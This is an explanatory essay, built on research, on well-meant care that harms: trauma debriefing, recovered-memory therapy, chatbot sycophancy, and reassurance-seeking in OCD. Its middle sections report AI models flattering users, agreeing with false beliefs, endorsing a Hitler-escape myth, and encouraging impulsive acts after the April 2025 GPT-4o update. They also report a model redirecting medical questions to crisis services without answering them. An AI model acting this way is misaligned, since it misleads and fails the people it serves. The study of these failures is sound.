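Critical incident stress debriefing was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Jeffrey Mitchell, a former firefighter and paramedic, developed the method for emergency workers in the early 1980s. A few days after the event, a leader takes a group through what happened, what each person thought at the time and what the worst part was. The leader then describes common stress symptoms and suggests ways of coping. Hospitals and employers adopted single sessions of this kind for all sorts of people, often before anyone had tested them.

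One of the most worrying trials, *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997), offered burns patients either a single debriefing or no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26 per cent of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9 per cent of the others. But the debriefed patients had started with more severe burns and more distress, which probably explains some of the gap.

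Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*, followed people for three years after a crash. Those who were badly shaken at first tended to recover if they had not been debriefed and to stay unwell if they had. This suggests that debriefing does the most harm to the people who seem to need it most.

The Cochrane review *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder* (2002), by Rose, Bisson and colleagues, covered 15 trials. A single session of debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. At about one year, the odds of PTSD were roughly 2.5 times as high with debriefing as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09), though this figure is based on very little data. The reviewers recommended that compulsory debriefing stop.

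Supporters of debriefing pointed out that Mitchell had designed it for groups of colleagues within a wider programme of support, whereas most of these trials gave it to individual patients in hospital. That is a fair objection to the claim of harm, but a weaker defence of the method. Adler, Litz and colleagues (2008) later tested group debriefing with 952 American peacekeepers in Kosovo, and it did not speed up their recovery compared with a stress-management class or no session.

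Debriefers are usually sympathetic, but the trials give no reason to think sympathy causes the harm. A more likely cause is going over the worst moments in detail while the person is still highly agitated, which could strengthen the memory or interrupt a recovery that would have happened anyway. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006). They assigned 236 survivors to a session about their feelings, a session about stress that gave only information, or no session. The three groups did about equally well overall. But among people who were very tense and jumpy at the start, those who explored their feelings had more symptoms at six weeks than those who had no session.

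### Memories recovered in therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that depression, eating disorders and many other problems were signs of childhood sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten. They used hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation to try to recover the memories. Therapists sometimes told patients who doubted the images that doubt was itself a sign of abuse. Some patients came to believe in crimes that almost certainly never happened, and families broke apart as a result.

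Loftus and Pickrell showed how suggestion can produce a false memory in *The Formation of False Memories* (1995). They gave 24 adults four short stories about their childhoods. Relatives had supplied three true ones, and the researchers had invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven of the 24 said they remembered all or part of the invented event. An apparently trustworthy source and some encouragement to try to remember were enough, without hypnosis or months of sessions.

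Getting lost is far milder than abuse, so this experiment can't show how easily a therapist could implant a memory of abuse. Figures from real patients are more alarming, but harder to interpret. In *Repressed memory accusations* (1997), Loftus described 30 claims patients made to a compensation scheme for crime victims in Washington state. Three of the 30 had thought about suicide before the memories emerged, and 20 did so afterwards. The number who had harmed themselves rose from one to eight. The patients were all seeking compensation and had no comparison group, so some might have got worse under any therapist. Recovering a true memory of abuse would also be distressing.

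Some recovered memories are true. Linda Williams (1994) interviewed 129 women whose childhood abuse appeared in hospital records from the time, and 38 per cent did not report that abuse when asked about their history 17 years later. Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues (2007), in *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, compared how often they could find outside support for different kinds of memory:

| How the person remembered the abuse | Memories with outside support |
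|---|---|
| Had always remembered it | 45% |
| Remembered it later, outside therapy | 37% |
| Remembered it during therapy | 0% |

Only 16 people had recovered their memory in therapy, and a memory without outside evidence may still be true, but the contrast points to the therapist's suggestions as the main source of the false memories. Patients often trusted these therapists deeply, and a caring manner may have made the suggestions easier to accept. But the harm came from treating an uncertain belief as fact. A therapist who says "Something seems to frighten you about that house" takes the fear seriously, while one who says "Your father abused you there" adds an explanation that the therapist has no way of knowing. This case most closely resembles a chatbot agreeing with a false belief, which a later section discusses.

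### Evidence that warmth helps

Research on ordinary therapy links warmth to better results. *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with more than 6,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the client's improvement. If both are roughly normally distributed, about 59 per cent of clients whose therapists were above average in empathy would improve more than average, compared with 41 per cent of other clients. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) also found a correlation of about 0.28 for the working alliance, across 295 studies. Positive regard, which means accepting and caring about the client as a person, had a smaller association in a meta-analysis by Farber, Suzuki and Lynch (2018), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14.

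In correlations like these, cause can run in either direction. A patient who is sleeping better by the third session will probably find her therapist more understanding, and therapists may find it easier to be warm to people who are getting better. Alliance questionnaires also measure more than warmth. They cover whether patient and therapist agree on goals and how to reach them, and a patient with a rather brisk therapist could score well on those questions.

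In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) avoided the problem of direction by controlling the practitioner's warmth. They assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, sham acupuncture from a practitioner who said very little, or sham acupuncture from one who was warm, attentive and confident. After three weeks, 28, 44 and 62 per cent respectively reported adequate relief. Both acupuncture groups received the same sham treatment, so the practitioner's manner must have produced the extra 18 percentage points. But relief from a bowel complaint over three weeks is quite different from recovery from depression, and the patients rated their own improvement, so a likeable practitioner might have influenced their ratings.

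### Confrontation and pressure

Coldness does not seem safer. For decades, many American alcohol programmes held that counsellors had to break down a drinker's denial, by arguing if necessary. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counsellor, a supportive one or a waiting list. The confrontational style provoked more arguing and denial. Across all the sessions, the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65).

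That correlation is striking, but the two counselling styles, which Miller and his colleagues had assigned at random, did not differ overall in their effect on drinking. The most stubborn drinkers may simply have provoked the most confrontation. An earlier study by Miller, Taylor and West (1980) supports the case for empathy, since clients drank less after treatment when observers had rated their counsellor as more empathic. But the study had only nine counsellors, so one or two gifted ones could account for the result.

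Encounter groups, which were fashionable around 1970, show that warmth and pressure can go together. Members met to express their feelings openly and tell one another hard truths. Lieberman, Yalom and Miles studied about 200 Stanford students in 18 such groups for *Encounter Groups: First Facts* (1973). They counted 16 "casualties", people who suffered lasting psychological harm that the researchers attributed to the group.

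The riskiest leaders were charismatic and intrusive. They challenged members aggressively and pushed them to reveal themselves, but many were also openly caring. Across all the groups, caring leaders tended to get better results, particularly if they also helped members make sense of their feelings. So if a leader who was both affectionate and overbearing hurt a student, it would make little sense to blame the affection, though it may have made the pressure harder to resist.

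### Grateful clients are not always better off

People often speak well of treatment that was unhelpful or harmful. About two thirds of the men McCord traced from the Cambridge-Somerville treatment group thought the programme had been helpful and improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most remembered their counsellors fondly. Yet the treatment group had done worse than the controls on almost every measure where McCord found a difference.

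The men may have been right about what they remembered. A counsellor who took a boy fishing and taught him to read did something good for him, and at 47 the man might well be grateful for it. But he could not compare his life with the one he would have had without the programme.

Debriefing produced the same gap over a much shorter time. Carlier, Voerman and Gersons (2000) studied 243 Dutch police officers after traumatic events at work. The debriefed officers were very satisfied with their sessions, but they had more PTSD symptoms than their undebriefed colleagues at one week and were no better off at six months. The peacekeepers in Kosovo also preferred debriefing to the stress-management class, although it did not help them recover faster. Most people recover from a shock without treatment, so someone who feels much better a month later can easily credit a session that did nothing.

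Ratings can also be too low. Rozental and colleagues note that a patient may do well in therapy and still be dissatisfied with the result. Other people may also see the result differently, as when a husband or colleague dislikes a patient becoming more assertive. Satisfaction does carry some information, since a client who feels insulted may leave before treatment can work. But it is a better measure of whether people felt respected and would come back than of whether they are better off, which it measures poorly. This is a serious problem for any system that learns how to comfort people from their ratings.

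## Does training a chatbot to be warm make it agree too much?

Training a chatbot to be warm often makes it agree too much, but it doesn't have to. In the best-known experiment, models retrained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers than the original models, and the difference was larger when the user stated a false belief. Later work suggests that some of the extra errors came from the retraining itself rather than the warmth, and that a model can stay warm while turning people down if its training examples show how. Training on people's ratings can also increase agreement, even when no one is trying to make the model warmer.

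### How an assistant becomes supportive

A language model that has only been pretrained might continue "I had a terrible day" as if it were a line from a novel. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a large set of ideal replies written by people or other models. If the replies to messages about a terrible day are sympathetic, the model's will be too.

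Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies to a message, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI scores, among other things, whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Preference training is the part of this process that adjusts the model towards the answers people prefer. People typically compare two replies and pick the better one. Because they can't judge every reply the model writes during training, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the score.

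Companies also shape a chatbot's character on purpose, using either method. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite OpenAI guidelines from February 2025 that call for an "empathetic" and "engaging" model, and a 2024 Anthropic statement about a "warm relationship" with users. They suggest that warmth might bring agreement because people who want to keep a friend often soften the truth or tell white lies, so warm language and agreement tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from.

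### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user writes, "My sister didn't call on my birthday, so she's cut me off." One reply agrees. Another is just as kind but says there could be other reasons. If 55 of every 100 raters choose the agreeing reply, a standard reward model turns that preference into a gap between the two scores:

reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when training optimises a model against such scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the replies' scores differ only because of agreement, their formula reduces to:

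odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes for a high score rather than keeping the model close to its starting point. Suppose the model agreed with 20 per cent of such messages before preference training, which is odds of 0.25:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies that agree |
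|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

So a preference that split the raters 55 to 45 can split the model's replies 93 to 7. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that agreed with only one such message in 1,000 would still agree with fewer than 1 per cent at a pressure of 10. The effect is largest where the model was about as likely to agree as to disagree. That probably includes most questions about why someone's sister didn't call.

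Real replies differ in many other ways, and raters often reward accuracy. Shapira and his colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On average, correcting replies scored higher for most questions, but agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These results may not hold for questions without a correct answer.

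Raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. The woman with the silent sister would be rating a reply to her own message if she clicked a thumbs-up button.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 20 per cent. But the penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement, and a reply such as "That must hurt, after everything you've done for her" is hard to classify.

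### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, described its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

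In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

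OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". People's satisfaction was a poor guide, as it had been with debriefing after trauma.

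By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in training, which should help with replies that people come to regret, but less with those they never recognise as harmful.

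OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject and that the company had released a model with clearly different goals. A rule like this affects a model only through the examples and scores that developers use to put it into practice, and in this case other scores outweighed it.

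### Five models made warmer

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show whether warmth causes agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change warmth alone. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models, one Mistral model, one Qwen model, and GPT-4o.

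To confirm that the models had become warmer, the researchers measured whether replies read more like something a friend or a stranger would say, and checked the result against human ratings. They then asked the original and warm models questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be marked right or wrong.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in general knowledge (4.9). Adding a sentence in which the user expressed sadness widened the gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

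The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Only part of that gap is extra agreement, because the warm models also made more errors when the user expressed no belief. The gap was 6.8 points on questions with neither a belief nor an emotion, so the false belief added roughly 4 points. When the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

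Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning itself had caused the extra errors, the cold models should have got worse too.

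Telling a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than retraining it to be warm. But when the user stated a false belief, warm instructions still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

### The figure of 30 per cent

News coverage gave a much larger number than 7.43. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced on the Oxford Internet Institute's website that warmth training made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Five months later, Trujillo Velásquez (2026) reported in the Colombian newspaper La República that friendly chatbots make up to 30 per cent more errors. The research paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, although the average rise in error rates was below 10 points on all four tests. The higher figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model, question and message.

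A 30 per cent increase in errors is also different from an increase of 30 percentage points. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, the first would mean 26 wrong answers and the second would mean 50. Taken literally, the newspaper's headline is too low, because the average relative increase was 60.3 per cent, with the largest increases on tests where the original models rarely made mistakes. But a reader who pictured 30 extra wrong answers in every 100 would overestimate the typical effect fourfold.

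A warm model can give wrong answers that don't sound like flattery. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model said he died in Berlin, but the warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and suggested that declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped.

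All five models date from 2024, several generations behind the chatbots people use now. The main tests used factual questions, whereas people in distress more often ask about their own lives. Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models also agree too readily when giving personal advice.

### Warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment was missing a control. A model can get worse after any fine-tuning if the new examples differ from the tasks on which researchers later test it. So they fine-tuned small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection in three versions, with the original replies, with warm replies, or with a tone that suited the subject. Changes for the Llama model, in percentage points, were:

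| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +20 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 | −3 | +2 |

Llama lost an average of about 7 points on these tests when trained on the original replies, which had no added warmth, and slightly less when trained on the warm ones. A DeepSeek model lost more from the original replies than from the warm ones on all four tests. So in small models, training without added warmth can cause a loss as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

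The two studies can probably both be right. The cold-trained models that kept their accuracy were much larger than the ones Shi and colleagues tested, and small models seem to lose more accuracy from any retraining. Cold rewriting may also have helped, since short, direct replies suit factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

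Retraining is harder to blame for sycophancy. On the test Shi and colleagues used, Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7 per cent of the time before any retraining, so warmth training could hardly have made it worse. But the result shows that a model can be extremely agreeable without extra training in warmth.

Another of their experiments does support the link. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that better matched the tests, and compared models trained to reply warmly to everything with models trained to use a tone suited to each subject. The always-warm models became less honest under pressure in all three families, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With a suitable tone, one model improved by 20 points and the other two lost 8 and 6. Both versions used the same user messages, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. However, the suitable-tone version gave firm replies to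 users who wanted agreement, and these may well have contradicted the user more often than the warm replies did.

The team also tried rewarding one small model directly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined and it resisted users' opinions slightly less. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run, but the method is closer to the preference training that companies use than training a model to imitate rewritten conversations is.

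Their results for emotional messages don't fit the earlier finding about sadness. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, honesty under pressure rose by 5 to 24 points. Medical reasoning usually got worse. The accuracy of the Llama model that hadn't been retrained fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services when they had asked a medical question. Redirecting people this way is caring in a sense, but it isn't agreeing with them, and it leaves their question unanswered.

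### Teaching a model to disagree warmly

If ordinary training data rarely shows someone being kind and saying no, a model trained on it may learn to treat the two as opposites. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy. They rewrote users' messages to sound blunt, sceptical and difficult, and paired them with warm replies that calmed things down without giving in. All four models they trained this way became warmer and less likely to help with harmful requests. Training on ordinary warm rewrites had made two of the four easier to talk into helping with such requests.

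Cheung and Yang did not measure sycophancy, and it is easier to tell when to refuse a dangerous request than when to doubt a user's claim that a sister has cut them off. But if warmth always made a model more compliant, their method should have failed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to train models on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

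Other researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy through activation steering, which edits a model's internal activity while it writes. They record the activity during sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, calculate the average difference, and use it to push the model away from sycophancy. This can easily reduce justified agreement too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering also made a model less likely to agree that the earth is round, even though its internal activity differed between justified agreement and sycophancy.

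Better-targeted edits may do less damage. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model represents agreement with users' factual errors separately from agreement with their opinions, and that steering the two separately reduced sycophancy more than a single edit did. The two overlapped heavily in a Gemma model, so steering them separately would probably help little there. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made patterns of activity for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), these patterns achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy produced by an edit designed for that purpose, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right.

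None of those edits tested whether the model stayed warm. The closest evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which found internal representations of emotions in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activity in the representations of positive emotions such as "loving" and "calm" was linked to sycophancy, and suppressing it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. So warmth and sycophancy do seem to be connected in at least one recent model. But turning down every positive emotion at once is a crude way to stop a model from agreeing, and it would probably make a person harsher too. Cheung and Yang's results suggest that the connection depends largely on the examples a model learns from, which developers can change.

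## Why can repeated reassurance make distress worse?

Reassurance can be kind and accurate and still prolong a person's distress if they keep asking for it. Each answer brings relief, which encourages them to ask again, and they never find out that the fear would have faded without an answer. Good evidence shows that reassurance wears off quickly in anxious people, and weaker evidence suggests that it makes their disorders worse over months. No experiment has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot has this long-term effect.

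### Doubt, question, relief, doubt

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts, urges or images, called obsessions, and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts, called compulsions. Compulsions include washing, checking and asking for reassurance. People with health anxiety also seek reassurance, usually about whether a bodily sensation means they are seriously ill.

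The psychologist Martin Seif explains in Psyche's *What to do when your urge for reassurance has gone too far* that ordinary reassurance "sticks" after someone asks once or twice. It usually doesn't stick for people with OCD. In *An Experimental Investigation of Factors Involved in Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, Parrish and Radomsky quote a woman who asked her boyfriend whether the stove was off and didn't quite trust his "yeah". Three years later he had to answer, "I saw it; I heard it; I know it; and I promise".

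Reassurance relieves distress, which makes the person more likely to ask for it again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: an act that removes something unpleasant becomes more likely the next time. Reassurance also moves some of the responsibility to someone else. One patient with OCD would pretend that a tap wasn't working properly so that another person would look at it and she wouldn't be to blame if the house flooded.

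Asking for reassurance also makes it harder for people to learn that they can cope without it. The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients deliberately face what they fear and refrain from the compulsion. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain that the treatment depends on a gap between what patients predict and what happens. For example, a man predicts that he won't cope unless somebody tells him the door is locked. If nobody tells him and he copes, he learns that his prediction was wrong, but if he asks after two minutes, he may well conclude that he coped only because he got an answer.

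The figures below are invented to show how repeated reassurance could make anxiety worse over a week. Daniel has health anxiety and fears that his headache is a sign of a brain tumour. He rates his anxiety from 0 to 100. In one version of the week he asks a chatbot about the headache whenever the fear rises, and in the other he waits instead of asking.

| Day | Asking: anxiety before | Asking: just after the answer | Questions that day | Waiting: anxiety at its worst | Waiting: an hour later |
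|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 20 | 1 | 60 | 55 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 25 | 2 | 75 | 60 |
| Wednesday | 65 | 30 | 3 | 70 | 50 |
| Thursday | 65 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Friday | 70 | 40 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Saturday | 70 | 45 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Sunday | 70 | 45 | 9 | 35 | 15 |

On Monday, asking looks far better because it lowers Daniel's fear to 20, while waiting leaves it at 55. Asking still looks slightly better on Thursday. By Sunday he has asked 34 questions, each answer calms him less than it did at first, and his fear starts higher. Real recoveries are slower and less steady than this, and some people's anxiety would not fall so neatly if they waited.

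### What patients report and what experiments show

The same reassurance can settle one person's question but keep another person asking. For *Reassuringly calm* (2015), Salkovskis and Kobori asked 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people how they felt after receiving reassurance. All three groups felt better at first. In the OCD and panic disorder groups, discomfort later returned, along with the urge to ask again. The healthy group had no significant resurgence of either.

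Participants were recalling how reassurance usually affected them, so their reports can't establish that the reassurance caused the later anxiety. An earlier survey by Kobori and Salkovskis, *Patterns of reassurance seeking and reassurance-related behaviours in OCD and anxiety disorders*, also had 153 participants with OCD and 50 with panic disorder. The participants were probably the same people in both papers, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

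For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Eight in each group sought reassurance every day. Everyone with OCD said it typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety said so, and both groups said their doubts soon returned. One woman would leave the doctor's consulting room and immediately think of something else she should have asked. Negative reinforcement alone doesn't easily explain why people keep asking when the answers don't help. Perhaps they keep hoping to find an answer that does.

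Parrish and Radomsky ran an experiment, so their results show cause and effect, although only in imagined situations. They randomly assigned 176 students to read stories about possible disasters, such as candles left burning in an empty house. The students then imagined asking someone about the danger. Some received a clear answer ("I remember seeing you blow out the candles"), while others were told vaguely that everything was probably fine. Vague answers led to more anxiety and stronger urges to ask again.

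This finding complicates the usual advice that chatbot developers should avoid false certainty. A hedged reply may be more honest but may still prompt an anxious person to immediately ask another question. Therapists deliberately leave patients uncertain, but they prepare them for it first.

The long-term claim has less direct support. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* cites research in which people who sought reassurance had more severe obsessions than those who did not, but severe obsessions would also give people more reason to seek it. Exposure and response prevention produces large improvements in OCD, and therapists using it normally ask patients to stop seeking reassurance. This is causal evidence that the treatment as a whole works, but patients change several habits at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from seeking less reassurance.

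### When the family answers

Clinicians call it "family accommodation" when relatives take part in a person's compulsions. A mother may answer the same question from her son 20 times at bedtime, check the locks for him or stop inviting guests because he fears germs. She does it out of love, and refusing can mean an hour of tears. Zaboski and colleagues report that when relatives do this, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. But relatives also accommodate more when someone is more ill, so we can't tell from the association alone which causes which.

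The American psychologist Eli Lebowitz developed Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a treatment that works entirely through parents. Parents learn to accommodate the child's anxiety less while telling the child that the fear is hard and that the child can cope with it. In a trial published in 2020, Lebowitz and his colleagues randomly assigned 124 anxious children to SPACE or to cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment. The children improved about as much in both groups, and accommodation fell further in the SPACE group.

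The trial is good evidence that changing how parents respond can help a child. But it had no untreated group, and parents in SPACE became more supportive as well as less accommodating, so it can't isolate the effect of giving fewer answers. The children's main diagnoses were anxiety disorders such as separation anxiety, not OCD.

### Depression and close friends

In depression, people more often seek reassurance about whether others care about them. The psychologist Thomas Joiner developed an account of this from James Coyne's 1970s work. For example, a depressed man asks his girlfriend whether she still loves him. She says yes, but he suspects she is only being kind and asks again. Eventually she gets irritated and pulls away, which seems to confirm his fear.

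Lisa Starr and Joanne Davila tested both parts of this account in a 2008 meta-analysis. Excessive reassurance-seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression across 38 studies, but only 0.14 with rejection by other people across 16 studies. Depressed people do seem to ask for reassurance more, but the evidence that asking drives others away is weak, and neither correlation shows that one thing causes the other.

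If Joiner is right that repeated requests for reassurance irritate a partner, a man who doubts his girlfriend's love might do less damage by asking a chatbot instead of her. The chatbot won't leave him because he asked too often. Taking his questions elsewhere might even help him keep the relationship, although he would still doubt that she loves him.

Friends can also keep distress going by talking about it at length. Amanda Rose, a psychologist who studies children's friendships, named this "co-rumination" in 2002. For example, two girls might go over why a boy hasn't replied, what he might have meant last week and how awful it feels, then start again. Rose and two colleagues later followed 813 children and teenagers for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both girls and boys, but it predicted increases in depression and anxiety only for girls. Girls who were already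 depressed or anxious also went on to co-ruminate more.

This is stronger evidence than a single survey because Rose measured symptoms twice. But Rose did not assign the girls to co-ruminate, and some may have had worsening troubles that gave them more to talk about. The closeness matters for chatbots because users who feel closer to one after a long talk about a problem will probably rate the conversation highly.

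### What a chatbot changes

People eventually get tired of giving the same reassurance. A partner who has said three or four times that the stove is off will stop answering, and the person asking will feel awkward. The Stanford psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude, whom Hepburn interviewed in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, calls this social friction. Someone asking a chatbot doesn't feel that awkwardness, because no other person is there.

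In *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Aboujaoude and Ashleigh Golden proposed a clinical model in which general-purpose chatbots can prolong OCD and anxiety disorders by reinforcing several tendencies at once, including reassurance-seeking, avoidance, an inability to bear uncertainty and a compulsive need to know. Aboujaoude told Hepburn about a patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he had to find the best possible route. With a chatbot suggesting improvements, planning took him 10 to 12 hours.

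Seeking reassurance in secret removes another check on how often someone does it. *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) describes research suggesting that people turn to the internet rather than to other people when they feel ashamed or fear judgement. Someone who has an intrusive thought about hurting a child, for example, could ask a chatbot whether the thought makes him a monster without telling his family. That privacy may be a relief, but it also means his family can't notice if he asks every night for a month.

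A chatbot can also keep answering the same fear in new words, while a relative eventually runs out of things to say about whether a door is locked. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a user can rephrase the question, or regenerate the reply, until the answer fits the exact doubt. They suspect that this makes chatbot reassurance unusually attractive, much as gull chicks peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. This is a hypothesis, and they say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on.

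### What users describe

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-one described using AI as part of a compulsion to seek reassurance, confess or hand over a decision. Several of these posters recognised the compulsion and asked the forum how to stop. One thought their friends saw an improvement in them, when they had just taken their questions to ChatGPT instead. Another also got reassurance from searching Google, but the answers were never as specific.

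Not all the posts were negative. One person said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had noticed the pattern and refused to keep answering. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI, selected those the site ranked as most relevant, and was the only person to code them. The posts can show that this use exists and what it feels like, but not how common it is or whether it made anyone's OCD worse.

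*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) is a psychiatrist's case report on "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She started using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. Within two years she was asking it whether her messages sounded aggressive, whether a new boyfriend was losing interest and whether she should have heard from graduate schools by now. Its predictions about graduate school made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

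Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. That instruction gave her one more thing to seek reassurance about, and she asked whether it was "just saying that". She concluded that she had lost confidence rather than ability. Armstrong accepts that a single case can't show that the chatbot caused this loss, and Hailey had sought reassurance from people long before she used ChatGPT.

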